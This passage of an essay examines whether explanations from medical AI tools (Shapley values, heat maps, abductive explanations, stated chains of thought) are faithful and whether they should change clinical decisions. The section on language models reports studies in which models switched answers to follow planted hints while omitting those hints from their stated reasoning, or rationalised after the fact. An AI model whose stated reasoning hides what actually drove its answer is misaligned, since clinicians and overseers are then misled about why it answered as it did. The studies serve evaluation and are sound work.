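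SHAP uses Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a payoff fairly among the players who earned it together. In medicine the features are the players and the predicted risk is the payoff. Let N be the set of all n features, and let v(S) be the predicted risk when the model has only the features in the set S. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

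where the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. The second bracket is the rise in risk from adding feature i to the features in S. The first bracket is the share of all possible orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i. The Shapley value is therefore the average rise in risk from adding the feature, over every order in which one could add them all.

Suppose a sepsis model puts the risk at 10% for a patient with neither high lactate nor advanced age, 25% with high lactate alone, 15% with advanced age alone and 40% with both. For a patient who has both, there are two orders to consider:

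| Order | Points from lactate | Points from age |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate first, then age | 25 − 10 = 15 | 40 − 25 = 15 |
| Age first, then lactate | 40 − 15 = 25 | 15 − 10 = 5 |
| Average | 20 | 10 |

So lactate gets 20 percentage points and age gets 10, which together account for the rise from 10% to 40%. The doctor can't see from these numbers that the two features interact. If their separate effects added up, the risk with both would be 30%. The other 10 points come from the combination, and the formula splits them equally between the two features.

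A different model could put the risk at 30% for lactate alone and 20% for age alone, with 10% for neither and 40% for both, as before. It would produce the same attributions, 20 for lactate and 10 for age, even though the two factors don't interact. The difference matters if the doctor suspects that someone mishandled the blood sample and the lactate is really normal. The patient's risk would then be 15% under the first model and 20% under the second.

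Real models have more features, and most models can't run with one missing. SHAP fills the gap with values from other patients, so the attributions depend on which patients the developer picks for comparison. The number of feature sets doubles with every added feature and passes a million at 20 features, so the software usually has to estimate the attributions from a sample of sets. For their X-rays, Chapagai and colleagues used 50 other images for comparison and 100 samples per explanation.

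An attribution also describes the model, not the patient's body. The 20 points attributed to lactate don't mean that lowering lactate would cut the patient's risk of sepsis by 20 points. The same caution applies to counterfactual explanations, which state what change in the data would change the output, for example a creatinine level below some value.

### Similar cases and interpretable models

Software can also explain an output by showing similar past cases. An image network turns every picture into a list of numbers, so a program can search an archive for the pictures whose numbers are closest to those of the new one. The dermatologist might see five earlier moles, four of which turned out to be melanomas. She is trained to compare such pictures herself, and the biopsy results are facts about real patients. But the search uses the network's measure of similarity, not hers, so it may match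 two pictures because the same camera took them. If the search is an add-on, the network did not use those five cases to produce its output.

Some models compute their output from similarities to stored examples, so those examples do contribute to the result. Grote discusses one such model for mammograms, by Barnett and colleagues, which imitates the way radiologists reason from earlier cases. It may still be unclear why the network scores two patches of tissue as similar.

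A fully interpretable model, such as a points score for moles, does not need a second method to explain it. The points are the complete reason for the recommendation, so an explanation that lists them is necessarily faithful.

### "Ersatz understanding"

The best-known attack on post hoc explanations in medicine is *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2021). It argues that a simpler model fitted to a black box's outputs can't match them perfectly, because if it did, a hospital could use the simpler model instead. So the explanation must be wrong for some patients, and a doctor can't know whether hers is one of them.

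Explanations can also be unstable. Babic and colleagues warn that changing a few pixels may produce a very different explanation, and that experts may be unable to say why. Different methods can also disagree about the same image. Chapagai and colleagues measured how strongly each method's map concentrated on the chest. For DenseNet-121, the Grad-CAM and SHAP results correlated fairly closely (0.66 to 0.79), but LIME's correlations with the other two ranged from 0.06 to 0.45. The explanation a doctor sees may therefore depend on which method the manufacturer chose.

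Babic and colleagues call the result "ersatz understanding", the false impression of understanding a black box better after reading a rationale that may have nothing to do with how it works. Their description of the methods fits LIME well but Grad-CAM less well, because Grad-CAM uses the network's own numbers and, in DenseNet-121, breaks the score down exactly. In that case, the false impression would come from the interpretability gap rather than from a bad approximation.

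Cinà and colleagues reply that the gap is much smaller for health records, because a glucose level, unlike a pixel, has meaning by itself. If "antibiotic ordered" came first in the list of features behind a sepsis alert, a doctor would know what it meant and could draw her own conclusions. This answers the complaint that explanations are hard to interpret, but a list of clear features can still misrepresent how the tool reached its conclusion.

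Another, more general reply is that science often explains things with models that are strictly false. The ideal gas law treats molecules as points that don't attract one another. No real gas is like that, yet the law explains why the pressure in a tyre rises on a hot day. So an explanation isn't worthless just because it simplifies. But physicists know roughly where the gas law becomes inaccurate, at high pressures and low temperatures. To use a LIME list in the same way, a doctor would need to know how closely the simple model matches the black box for patients like hers.

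### Testing heat maps for faithfulness

According to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, a faithful explanation map should highlight every region that substantially influences the output and no others. Researchers have to check this by altering the model or the image and seeing whether the map changes accordingly, because looking at the map alone isn't enough.

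In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues proposed replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, all at once or layer by layer, and comparing the heat maps before and after. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so if the map hardly changes, it can't be showing what the trained network learned. They also proposed comparing the map with one from a network trained on shuffled labels. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) recounts that two common methods, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, were insensitive to such changes. Grote adds that Arun and colleagues replicated the study with medical images in 2021.

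These failures may reflect the test images as much as the methods. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the task. Guided backpropagation passed when the images contained several objects and only one determined the label.

Passing the randomisation test shows little about how useful a map is. Both networks that Chapagai and colleagues trained passed with Grad-CAM, since randomising the final layer left almost no correlation between the old and new maps. But the maps were of little use for telling right outputs from wrong ones. The team tested the networks on X-rays from the hospital that had supplied the training images, from Stanford and from two hospitals in Hanoi, and between 47% and 66% of the findings the networks flagged were false alarms.

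For DenseNet-121, a sensible-looking map, meaning one concentrated on the chest, helped distinguish correct flags from false alarms at only one of three sites. The probability that a randomly chosen correct flag had a more concentrated map than a randomly chosen false alarm was 0.48 at the training hospital, 0.49 at Stanford and 0.62 in Hanoi (0.5 is chance). The network's own confidence did better at all three, with 0.65, 0.61 and 0.69. Chapagai and colleagues suggest that a confident false alarm also rests on strong evidence, which lies in the chest just as it does for a true finding. However, they tested only one summary of each map, and no radiologists took part.

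They also checked whether the hottest point of the map fell inside the area that radiologists had outlined for a finding. It did for 57.5% of findings with DenseNet-121, compared with 88.8% when other radiologists marked the spot. This is a poor result for plausibility, but it doesn't show that the maps were unfaithful, because the network may have relied on something outside the outline.

Altering the image can test whether a heat map shows what the network relied on. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026) describes a test that covers each cell of a 16-by-16 grid with a patch of average brightness and records how much the network's score changes. If the heat map is faithful, the cells that change the score most should be the reddest. The paper cites earlier correlations for Grad-CAM of only 0.21 for DenseNet-121 and 0.17 for another standard network. But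 X-rays don't normally contain blank squares, so some of the change in score may be a reaction to the square itself. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* warns that filling in a fixed value can distort such tests.

In *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied six open models that give written answers to questions about an image. To choose test cases, they used an image-editing program, rather than blank squares, to remove a finding from the area an expert had marked. They kept a case only if this edit flipped the model's answer and editing the rest of the X-ray left it unchanged. They therefore knew which area the answer depended on in each of the 3,940 remaining cases.

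None of 11 existing explanation methods reliably found the area the expert had marked. Xiong and colleagues scored each method by overlap, which is the area marked by both the method and the expert divided by the area marked by either. On one of three datasets, the best existing method averaged 39%, by marking areas so large that they almost always included the right one. On another, the best average was 14%. Their own method, which blanks out one named part of the anatomy at a time and measures the effect, reached 54% on the first dataset, a clear improvement, but only 15% on the second.

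### A language model's stated reasons

A language model writes its output piece by piece, and each piece depends on everything before it. A chain of thought written before the answer can therefore influence it, whereas reasons written afterwards can't have done so. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues point out in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) that the practical purpose of a chain of thought is to give the model more room for computation. Users often see only a summary of the chain, written by a smaller model.

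Reading a model's reasons carefully does not show whether they are faithful. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) notes that a model's answer can be correct and its reasoning complete even though the stated reasoning did not cause the answer. It reports that in 2023 Turpin and colleagues steered models' answers with cues that never appeared in the models' explanations. In 2025 Arcuschin and colleagues found after-the-fact rationalisation without planting any cues, at rates that varied widely between models.

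Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, applied such tests to medicine, using ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all since superseded. The models answered 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, giving up to five reasoning steps per question and quoting the passage each step relied on. The researchers then blacked out one quoted passage at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer.

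Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar test on 150 questions with six models, most of them small or older. Each model named the clinical concepts behind its answer, and the researchers removed them from the question one by one. Removing a concept changed the answer in 23.3% of cases.

The other 77% or 90% of the reasons may still have contributed to the diagnosis. One exam question in Afolabi and colleagues' study describes a baby with repeated infections, silver hair and microbes trapped in large bubbles inside his white blood cells. The options include Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare inherited disease that fits all these findings. A specialist might honestly cite both the hair and the cells, and still give the same diagnosis if either one were hidden. Removing findings one at a time misses reasons that back each other up, so Afolabi and colleagues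 call their figure a lower bound. Shapley values handle this better because they also count what a finding adds when the others are absent.

Redundancy may also explain why, in Bolla and colleagues' study, removing a concept changed 21% of the models' right answers but 40% of their wrong ones. The researchers suspect instead that models often reach correct answers through shortcuts and then justify them in clinical language. But models tend to be right on easy questions, where several findings point to the same answer, so removing one may not change it. Wrong answers may also be less stable to begin with. When the researchers repeated the unaltered questions, the models' average consistency ranged from 73% to 96%, so some of the changes attributed to removing a concept may have been chance.

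In their other main test, whose results are harder to explain away, Afolabi and colleagues added a line to each question stating that a particular option was correct. When this hint was wrong, the models switched to the hinted answer in 72% to 82% of cases, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their reasoning, and Claude mentioned it about half the time. A doctor reading that reasoning would often have missed the main cause of the answer. A referral letter that suggests a diagnosis might have a similar effect in a clinic, though the study did not test this.

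Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a chain of thought that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, because no short text can include everything that influenced a large network. They tested small general-purpose models on non-medical questions and sampled many answers to each. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 chains mentioned it was close to 90% for one model but below 50% for the other two. When the hint was hidden in the prompt's formatting, sampling more chains made little difference.

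Zaman and Srivastava also took chains that had left out the hint and replaced the whole text with an ellipsis. In many settings this changed the answer more than 20% of the time, so those chains had some influence on it. They are right that leaving out a hint doesn't prove the rest of the reasoning is made up. But this doesn't help a doctor much, because a doctor reads one chain, not 16, and needs an explanation that includes the decisive influence. One that omits it is a bad explanation for the doctor, whatever the reason for the omission.

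Lack and colleagues would actively discourage asking models to give users reasons for their outputs, which seems too strong. A doctor can check whether the baby has silver hair and whether silver hair supports the diagnosis without knowing how the model arrived at it. She is then treating the text as an argument about the patient. It may be a good argument, but it isn't reliable evidence of why the model gave that answer.

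### Explanations that come with a proof

Formal abductive explanations remove the doubt about faithfulness. *Bridging AI and Clinical Reasoning* (Sonna and Grastien, 2026) defines such an explanation as a minimal set of a patient's features whose values guarantee the model's output. Any patient with the same values for those features gets the same output, whatever else is in their record.

To find such a set, a program starts with all the patient's features and tries removing them one at a time. After each removal, it checks whether any possible patient with the same remaining features would get a different output. If so, the program puts the feature back; otherwise the feature is unnecessary and stays out. This check is a proof over all possible inputs, like those in formal verification.

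The sepsis model with risks of 10%, 25%, 15% and 40% shows how this differs from an attribution. Suppose the patient has both high lactate and advanced age. If the software raises an alert at a risk of 20%, high lactate alone guarantees the alert, so the abductive explanation is "high lactate". At a threshold of 30%, the explanation must include both features. At 12%, either feature is enough, so there are two correct explanations, and the program will report whichever it finds first unless someone asks for all of them. The Shapley values are 20 for lactate and 10 for age at every threshold, because they explain the risk rather than the alert.

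The proof shows that the model relies on certain features, but not that they are good reasons for its conclusion. Sonna and Grastien applied the method to models that predicted who had sought treatment, using a survey of 1,242 people that was mostly about mental health at work in the technology industry. For the logistic regression model, being a US citizen was relevant in 158 of the 553 positive cases, more than any other feature. Citizenship may well be correlated with seeking treatment, perhaps through insurance, but it isn't a symptom. In the extreme case, if a tool flags everyone, the abductive explanation for every patient is the empty set, because no feature is needed to guarantee the flag.

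Size also limits this method. The models in this study were simple and used at most 13 yes-or-no features, which allow only 8,192 different combinations. For a photograph, an abductive explanation would be a set of pixels. The dermatologist would face the interpretability gap again, because a proof that those pixels were sufficient for the network's conclusion would not show what the network had responded to in them.

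### Do interpretable models cost accuracy?

A hospital could avoid most of these problems by using an interpretable model if it were accurate enough, and for tables of patient data it often may be. Babic and colleagues, who want regulators to judge tools on safety and effectiveness, accept that complex models don't do much better when the data consist of fairly few meaningful features. Cinà and colleagues cite a stroke prediction model by Letham and colleagues that matched the most accurate machine learning methods and was as easy to read as an ordinary clinical score. Grote reports that Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist and the best-known advocate of interpretable models, goes further and denies that black boxes are necessarily more accurate.

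This doesn't make every simple model a good one, as Epic's first sepsis model showed at Michigan.

Images are harder for simple models because the pixels must first be turned into meaningful features. For example, a doctor or another network has to decide whether a mole's border is irregular before a scoring rule can use that feature. Babic and colleagues expect that requiring models simple enough to explain would reduce accuracy for images and genetic data. They base this on the complexity of such data, not on a comparison of particular tools. Grote doubts that fully simple models are feasible for such tasks and prefers hybrids like the mammography model, which combine a deep network with parts that people can follow.

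DenseNet-121's last step is a weighted sum of 1,024 patterns. Anyone could read that sum if the patterns had names like "irregular border", so a hybrid has to make its network work with patterns that doctors recognise. This restriction might reduce accuracy, since the network could no longer use other patterns that help.

Even a small loss of accuracy would matter to some patients. Among 1,000 urgent skin referrals with 60 cancers, a tool whose sensitivity was three percentage points lower would miss about two more cancers. Babic and colleagues would accept a loss of accuracy in some cases, such as allocating scarce dialysis machines, where fairness requires everyone to know the rules in advance. But they would choose the more accurate black box for diagnosing an abnormal heart rhythm.

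## How do a guarantee and an explanation change what the doctor should do?

The dermatologist can remove the mole on the man's back or leave it. A guarantee or an explanation benefits him only if it leads her to choose better. A short calculation shows when either one should change her decision. Its figures for moles are round numbers chosen for illustration, not measurements of a real tool.

### The action threshold

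Doctors usually have to act before they are certain, so they need to know how probable a disease must be before acting is worthwhile. The standard answer comes from the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, and Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, restate it. Let B be the net benefit of acting when the patient has the disease, and H the net harm of acting when he doesn't. If p is the probability of disease, acting does more good than harm on average when

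p × B > (1 − p) × H, which means p > H / (H + B).

The right-hand side is the action threshold. Suppose a biopsy (here, cutting out the whole mole) does nine times as much good when the mole is a melanoma as harm when it is benign. The threshold is then 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%.

Other decisions have very different thresholds. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives the example of malaria, which can kill quickly, so doctors may treat it even when it isn't very probable. They want to be nearly certain before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion. A tool can therefore be accurate enough for one decision but not for another.

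The threshold also depends on the patient's values, which Djulbegovic and colleagues add to the formula as a weight on the harm of treatment. A biopsy leaves a scar whether or not the mole is a melanoma, so the ninefold benefit is ten units of good minus one of harm. For a man who minds the scar twice as much, the harm is two units and the net benefit is eight, so his threshold is 20%.

### What a flag justifies on its own

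Suppose the tool has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and 2% of the moles it assesses are melanomas. Among 1,000 moles, it flags 18 of the 20 melanomas and 98 of the 980 harmless ones. A flagged mole therefore has a 15.5% chance of being a melanoma (18 out of 116). That is above 10%, so if the dermatologist knows nothing else about the mole, she should biopsy it, even though the tool has given no reasons.

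In a clinic where only 0.5% of the moles are melanomas, the same tool would flag 4.5 melanomas and 99.5 harmless moles per 1,000. A flagged mole would have a 4.3% chance of being melanoma, which is too low for the flag alone to justify a biopsy. The flag is enough to justify one once about 1.2% of the moles are melanomas, so the hospital needs to know the percentage in its own clinic.

If the manufacturer guarantees only a sensitivity of at least 80% and a specificity of at least 85%, the chance of melanoma after a flag in the first clinic could be as low as 9.8%. That is just below the dermatologist's threshold, although the tool may well perform better than guaranteed.

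Given a conformal prediction set, Zhu and colleagues choose the action whose worst outcome, across all the diagnoses in the set, is the least bad. If the set is "melanoma or harmless mole", the worst outcome is an untreated melanoma, so the rule recommends a biopsy. This suits a doctor who cares more about avoiding disasters than about the average result, but it offers no protection against a diagnosis outside the set. In the earlier example, the software kept only diagnoses with a probability of at least 20%. If a mole had a 15% chance of being melanoma, the set would exclude melanoma and the dermatologist would leave the mole in place, although 15% is above her action threshold. The 90% coverage guarantee could still hold, because the developer chose that figure without considering the harms and benefits of a biopsy.

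### What a heat map adds

Now suppose the tool also produces a heat map. In tests, the hottest area lay on the lesion in 90% of true alarms and 40% of false ones. In the other cases it lay on a hair, a ruler or the surrounding skin. In the clinic where 2% of moles are melanomas, the flags divide as follows:

| Flags per 1,000 moles | Melanomas | Harmless moles | Chance of melanoma |
|---|---|---|---|
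| Map on the lesion | 16.2 | 39.2 | 29% |
| Map off the lesion | 1.8 | 58.8 | 3.0% |
| All flags | 18 | 98 | 15.5% |

With a threshold of 10%, the dermatologist should take a biopsy if the map is on the lesion but not if it is off. Compared with a biopsy for every flag, this spares about 61 patients per 1,000 the procedure, 59 of whom have harmless moles. The other two have melanomas that are missed, in addition to the two that the tool never flagged. At a 10% threshold, missing one melanoma is as bad as nine needless biopsies. Missing 1.8 melanomas is therefore as bad as 16.2 needless biopsies, so avoiding 58.8 needless biopsies is worth it.

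Many people would value catching a melanoma more highly than that. If a needed biopsy did more than about 33 times as much good as a needless one does harm, the threshold would be below 3.0%, and she should take a biopsy after every flag, whatever the map showed. For the man who minds the scar, the threshold is 20%. The probability of melanoma after a flag exceeds that only if the map is on the lesion, so whether she should take a biopsy depends on the explanation.

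If the map also lay on the lesion in 90% of false alarms, the chance of melanoma would stay at 15.5% wherever the map pointed. The map should then not affect her decision, even if it were perfectly faithful and looked convincing. An explanation should affect the decision only to the extent that it distinguishes right outputs from wrong ones, and somebody has to measure how well it does that.

Even an informative map may not change what the doctor should do. In the second clinic, where 0.5% of moles are melanomas, the chance of melanoma after a flag is 9.2% if the map falls on the lesion and 0.7% if it falls elsewhere, and neither justifies a biopsy. Pauker and Kassirer showed in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) that a diagnostic test is worth doing only if the probability of disease lies between two limits, because outside them the doctor would do the same whatever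 the result. If reading the map has no downside, the limits here are 4.7% and 40%. Before the doctor reads the map, the chance after a flag is 4.3%, just below that range.

Real maps can be much less informative than the one in this example. Figures from Chapagai and colleagues imply that, at the Hanoi hospitals, the half of DenseNet-121's flags with the most concentrated maps included 57% of its correct flags and 44% of its false alarms. If a map for moles separated correct flags from false alarms that weakly, the chance of melanoma would be 19% with a concentrated map and 12% without one, and the dermatologist should take a biopsy in both cases. Splitting the flags by the network's confidence instead would give a 25% chance for the more confident flags and 9% for the less confident ones, which would change her decision for the less confident group.

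Flags with concentrated maps were more likely to be correct only in Hanoi. At the training hospital, false alarms made up 64.8% of the flags with the most concentrated maps, slightly more than the 63.6% among all flags. A formula fitted at the training hospital detected errors in Hanoi less well when it combined map concentration with confidence than when it left the maps out. A figure like "90% of true alarms and 40% of false ones" therefore needs checking at each hospital that relies on it.

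*Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (Jin, Li and Hamarneh, 2022) compared 16 heat-map methods on brain tumour scans. It scored each map by how well it picked out the tumour on the scans where it mattered most. For 12 of the methods, the scores for right and wrong outputs differed by more than chance would explain, but they overlapped so much that a doctor would learn little from a single map about whether the output was right. The six neurosurgeons who rated maps agreed only slightly more than they would by chance, so whether a map looks right may depend on who reads it.

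The software computes the map from the same photograph the dermatologist sees. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) proves that an ideal reasoner, who already extracts everything relevant from the image and the output, gains nothing from an explanation computed from them. Doctors aren't ideal reasoners, so a map may still help by drawing the dermatologist's attention to something she had missed in the photograph.

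Guo and colleagues therefore propose judging explanations by how much they improve decisions. They tested LIME, SHAP and two kinds of similar-case explanation on a biopsy decision based on hospital records and chest X-rays. None of the four, on its own, added much to the decisions implied by the radiologists' reports. However, a rule-based program inferred those decisions, so the test couldn't show whether an explanation would have helped a radiologist see more in the X-ray. The test also set the threshold for a biopsy at 50%, much higher than a doctor would choose for a suspected melanoma.

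### When the doctor and the tool disagree

The calculation has so far left out the dermatologist's own opinion, which is that the mole is benign. Her opinion deserves more weight the less her evidence overlaps with the tool's. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one patient in 1,000. The doctor and the tool each catch 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy patients. If only one of them has assessed the patient and raises a flag, the chance of disease is 6.5%. If both flag the patient based on separate evidence, it is 83.1%. If both relied on the same X-ray, the second flag adds almost nothing.

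The dermatologist and her software are looking at the same mole, so they will tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose that her eye alone has a sensitivity and a specificity of 80%. The table compares two possibilities for the 116 flagged moles, one where her errors are independent of the tool's and one where they partly coincide:

| Flagged moles | Melanomas | Harmless moles | Chance of melanoma |
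|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, she is suspicious too | 14.4 | 19.6 | 42% |
| Independent errors, she thinks it benign | 3.6 | 78.4 | 4.4% |
| Shared errors, she is suspicious too | 15.2 | 58.8 | 21% |
| Shared errors, she thinks it benign | 2.8 | 39.2 | 6.7% |

In both versions the chance of melanoma is below 10% when she disagrees with the flag, so she should leave the mole, even though the flag alone would justify a biopsy. But if the threshold were 5%, she should do a biopsy in one version and not in the other. Agreement between her and the tool is also much weaker evidence of melanoma when their errors are shared. A doctor who wrongly treats the tool as an independent second opinion would think the chance of melanoma was 42% when it was really 21%.

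Amin and colleagues call this mistake correlation neglect and show that it can make a doctor's decisions worse with an informative tool than without one. Radiologists seem to make this mistake. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports a 2023 experiment by Agarwal and colleagues in which radiologists ignored the overlap between the AI's predictions and their own evidence, and also gave those predictions too little weight.

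A hospital can find out which row of the table applies by asking its dermatologists to record their opinion before they see the AI's output, then calculating what share of the flagged moles they had called benign were melanomas. That share is more useful for the man being examined than the overall 15.5%. Measuring it requires a biopsy or long follow-up of the disputed moles to establish which were melanomas, but no explanations from the AI.

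Some of her evidence isn't available to the tool. If the man says the mole has looked the same for twenty years, the software can't have taken that into account, because it had only a photograph. To know this, she needs a list of the tool's inputs rather than an explanation of its output. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026), a resident made a similar point about AICare, which works from health records and so can miss bedside signs such as swelling or a subtle change in a patient's mental state.

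An explanation is most useful in a disagreement when it contains a claim that the doctor can check. One of AICare's written recommendations mentioned a digestive disease although the patient's record showed none. A doctor who spots such an error has good reason to look more closely, but the output may still be right. *Fool Me Once?* (2024), a study of explanations for chest X-rays, points out that an explanation can be mostly wrong when the prediction is correct, and vice versa. If the mistake is in the data, the best response is to correct the record and run the tool again. The new output will show whether the error mattered. The explanation can't show this because it may not reflect how the tool reached its output.

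It is harder to know what to do with a reason that is merely unfamiliar. One doctor in the AICare study, who usually concentrated on albumin and potassium, said the system's emphasis on sodium and parathyroid hormone would prompt her to consult the literature. Another distrusted the system because she thought the priority it gave to cystatin C, a marker of kidney function, contradicted medical knowledge. Neither reaction shows whether the output was right. A doctor who rejects every output with an unfamiliar reason will avoid some errors, but she will also reject correct outputs based on something she doesn't know. To choose well, she would need to know how often outputs with such reasons have been correct.

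In the survey by Jin and colleagues, five of the six neurosurgeons said they would probably consult a heat map when they doubted the AI's prediction. If doctors read maps mainly when they disagree with the AI, researchers should measure how well the maps work in those cases. A map might separate true from false alarms well overall but poorly in disputed cases. For instance, the disputed false alarms might be harmless moles with irregular borders, and the map might highlight exactly those borders.

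### Emergencies

Sometimes a doctor has no time to read an explanation. Suppose a sepsis alert is right 20% of the time, and prompt treatment does 19 times as much good for a patient with sepsis as it does harm to one without it. Treatment is then justified whenever the probability of sepsis is above 5%, so the alert alone is enough. An explanation would have to cut the odds of sepsis almost fivefold to change that decision, and the patient could get worse while the doctor reads it. Any harm from the delay narrows the range of probabilities in which the explanation is worth consulting.

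In a routine clinic, the extra time is small. Senior clinicians in the AICare study averaged 132 seconds per case with the system and 114 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Eighteen seconds don't matter when planning someone's kidney care, but they might during a resuscitation. A guarantee is more useful in an emergency because the hospital can check it months beforehand. Even then, a doctor should take the second needed to notice that an alert is based on a blood pressure reading from a loose cuff.

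Urgency doesn't always favour acting on the output. Clot-dissolving drugs can rescue a stroke patient but can also cause bleeding in the brain. The threshold for giving them may therefore be high even when the decision can't wait, and an alert that is right 20% of the time may not meet it. If the doctor has no time for an explanation or another test, the right decision could be to withhold the drug.

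### Findings that no human can check

The dermatologist can at least compare a heat map with the mole. An anaesthetist using the tool that predicts a drop in blood pressure from the pulse wave can't make a similar check, because she doesn't know what the wave looks like before a drop. If the software highlighted part of the curve, she couldn't tell whether it was a good reason for the prediction. She has to base her decision on how often the predictions come true.

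The threshold formula changes too, because the tool predicts an event rather than detecting a disease. For such cases, Djulbegovic and colleagues recommend treating when the risk of the event exceeds the treatment's harm divided by the share of events it prevents. If a drug prevents half of the pressure drops, and its side effects are on average 5% as bad as a drop, the anaesthetist should give it when the predicted risk is above 10%.

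Checking those predictions is harder than checking a biopsy result. If she gives the drug and the pressure stays up, she can't tell whether the drug worked or the alert was false. The hospital would need results from similar patients who had an alert but weren't treated, ideally from a randomised trial.

Explanations could still be useful here even if nobody understood them. A program could measure some property of the highlighted curve and compare it with what happened to the patients, as Chapagai and colleagues did with the concentration of their maps. If that property helped to separate right predictions from wrong ones, the developer could build it into the tool's risk estimate. The anaesthetist would then see a more accurate number without having to read the explanation. She could still improve on that number if she knew something that wasn't in the software's data, such as that the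 surgeon was about to release a clamp.

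## Is a doctor justified in acting on a validated tool that gives no reasons?

In a clinic where 2% of moles are melanomas, the man's mole had a 15.5% chance of being one once the software flagged it, which was above the 10% threshold for a biopsy. Suppose the dermatologist can't judge the mole herself because she rarely sees that kind. If the man asks why she wants to cut it out, she can only answer that the software flagged it and that about one in six flagged moles turns out to be a melanoma. Philosophers disagree about whether that answer is good enough.

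### The case for relying on tested tools

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and researchers still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood. The philosopher Alex John London used both examples in 2019 to defend accurate black boxes. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) set out his argument to oppose it in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*. They add other treatments that its defenders cite, such as penicillin, paracetamol and electroconvulsive therapy for severe depression. If a doctor may prescribe lithium because trials show it works, it seems she may also act on a black box that has passed similar tests.

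London also thinks that medicine's explanations are often less reliable than its test results, and the history of medicine has many examples that support him. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, which removes the breast and the chest muscle beneath it, because they believed that taking out as much tissue as possible would stop the cancer from returning. Trials eventually showed that they were wrong. Another theory was that large doses of vitamins prevent cancer. But in one trial, people at high risk of lung cancer who took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A developed more lung cancer than those who didn't, and more of them died.

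*Putting explainable AI in context* (Theunissen and Browning, 2022) quotes London's conclusion that when causal knowledge is fragmentary, the most important task is to test whether something works. He says patients suffer when the demand for explanations takes priority over testing, and he calls a blanket preference for simpler but less accurate models a "lethal prejudice".

This history is a good reason to test treatments, however convincing the theory behind them. It is weaker evidence against explaining AI outputs, because an explanation such as "the network reacted to the left edge of the mole" is about the software, not about melanoma. A doctor who wants that explanation repeats the surgeons' mistake only if she takes a plausible rationale as proof that the output was right.

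Defenders of validation also point out that doctors are black boxes. Hatherley and colleagues cite work by Zerilli and others on how often people are wrong about their own motives and make up reasons afterwards. If an experienced dermatologist says a mole "just looks wrong", she has hardly given a reason, but many colleagues would biopsy it because of her experience. A tool's track record is usually easier to measure than hers.

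Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, don't want doctors to judge individual outputs by their explanations. Cinà and colleagues summarise their reason, which is that a doctor often can't tell whether an explanation for one patient makes sense and falls back on intuition. In a passage that Holm quotes, they ask instead for validation "across as many diverse and distinct populations as possible", with evidence that patients do better and that marginalised groups don't suffer disproportionately. (Ghassemi still sees a use for explanations in auditing tools, according to Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, a report on one of her talks.)

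The DERM studies wouldn't meet that demanding standard, because they included very few patients with black or brown skin. So a doctor can hold the Validation View and still refuse to rely on some of the tools now in use.

### From reliability to belief, and from belief to action

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, offer a theory of why a good record justifies trust. It is a form of reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually gets things right. People can be justified in trusting their memories without knowing how memory works. In the same way, Durán and Jongsma argue, hospital staff can be justified in trusting a chemotherapy dose because a reliable program calculated it. They accept four kinds of evidence that a program is reliable:

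- *Verification and validation*: developers compare the program's results with known solutions and with real data.
- *Robustness analysis*: researchers check whether a result reflects something real or is a by-product of the way they built the model.
- *Track record*: people have used the program, or programs like it, successfully or unsuccessfully before.
- *Expert knowledge*: specialists in the field have assessed the program and its results.

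They suggest adding insight into how the model works as a fifth, and at one point call such transparency "necessary, although not sufficient" for reliability. This is hard to reconcile with their main claim that reliabilism doesn't require transparency. That claim seems right, since a hospital can count the melanomas a tool misses without knowing how it works.

Durán and Jongsma object that explanations only move the problem of trust from the diagnostic tool to the explanation. If a second program draws a heat map to explain the first, the doctor needs some reason to believe the heat map, and she can't follow the second program either. But they would deal with the same worry about the diagnostic tool by testing it, and researchers can test explanation methods too. Many existing methods do badly in such tests, which is a good reason not to rely on them, but it doesn't show that a doctor could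 never be justified in trusting an explanation.

The tool's reliability also justifies only a belief about risk. The man's mole is probably harmless even after the flag, so the dermatologist is justified in believing that he has a 15.5% chance of melanoma, but not that he has it. Even this figure depends on whether she groups him with all patients or only with those whose photographs are blurred. Philosophers call this the generality problem. One can describe the process behind any belief more broadly or more narrowly, and the success rate varies with the description. Reliabilism alone doesn't settle which rate counts. In practice, the doctor can ask for results from the narrowest relevant group that still has enough cases.

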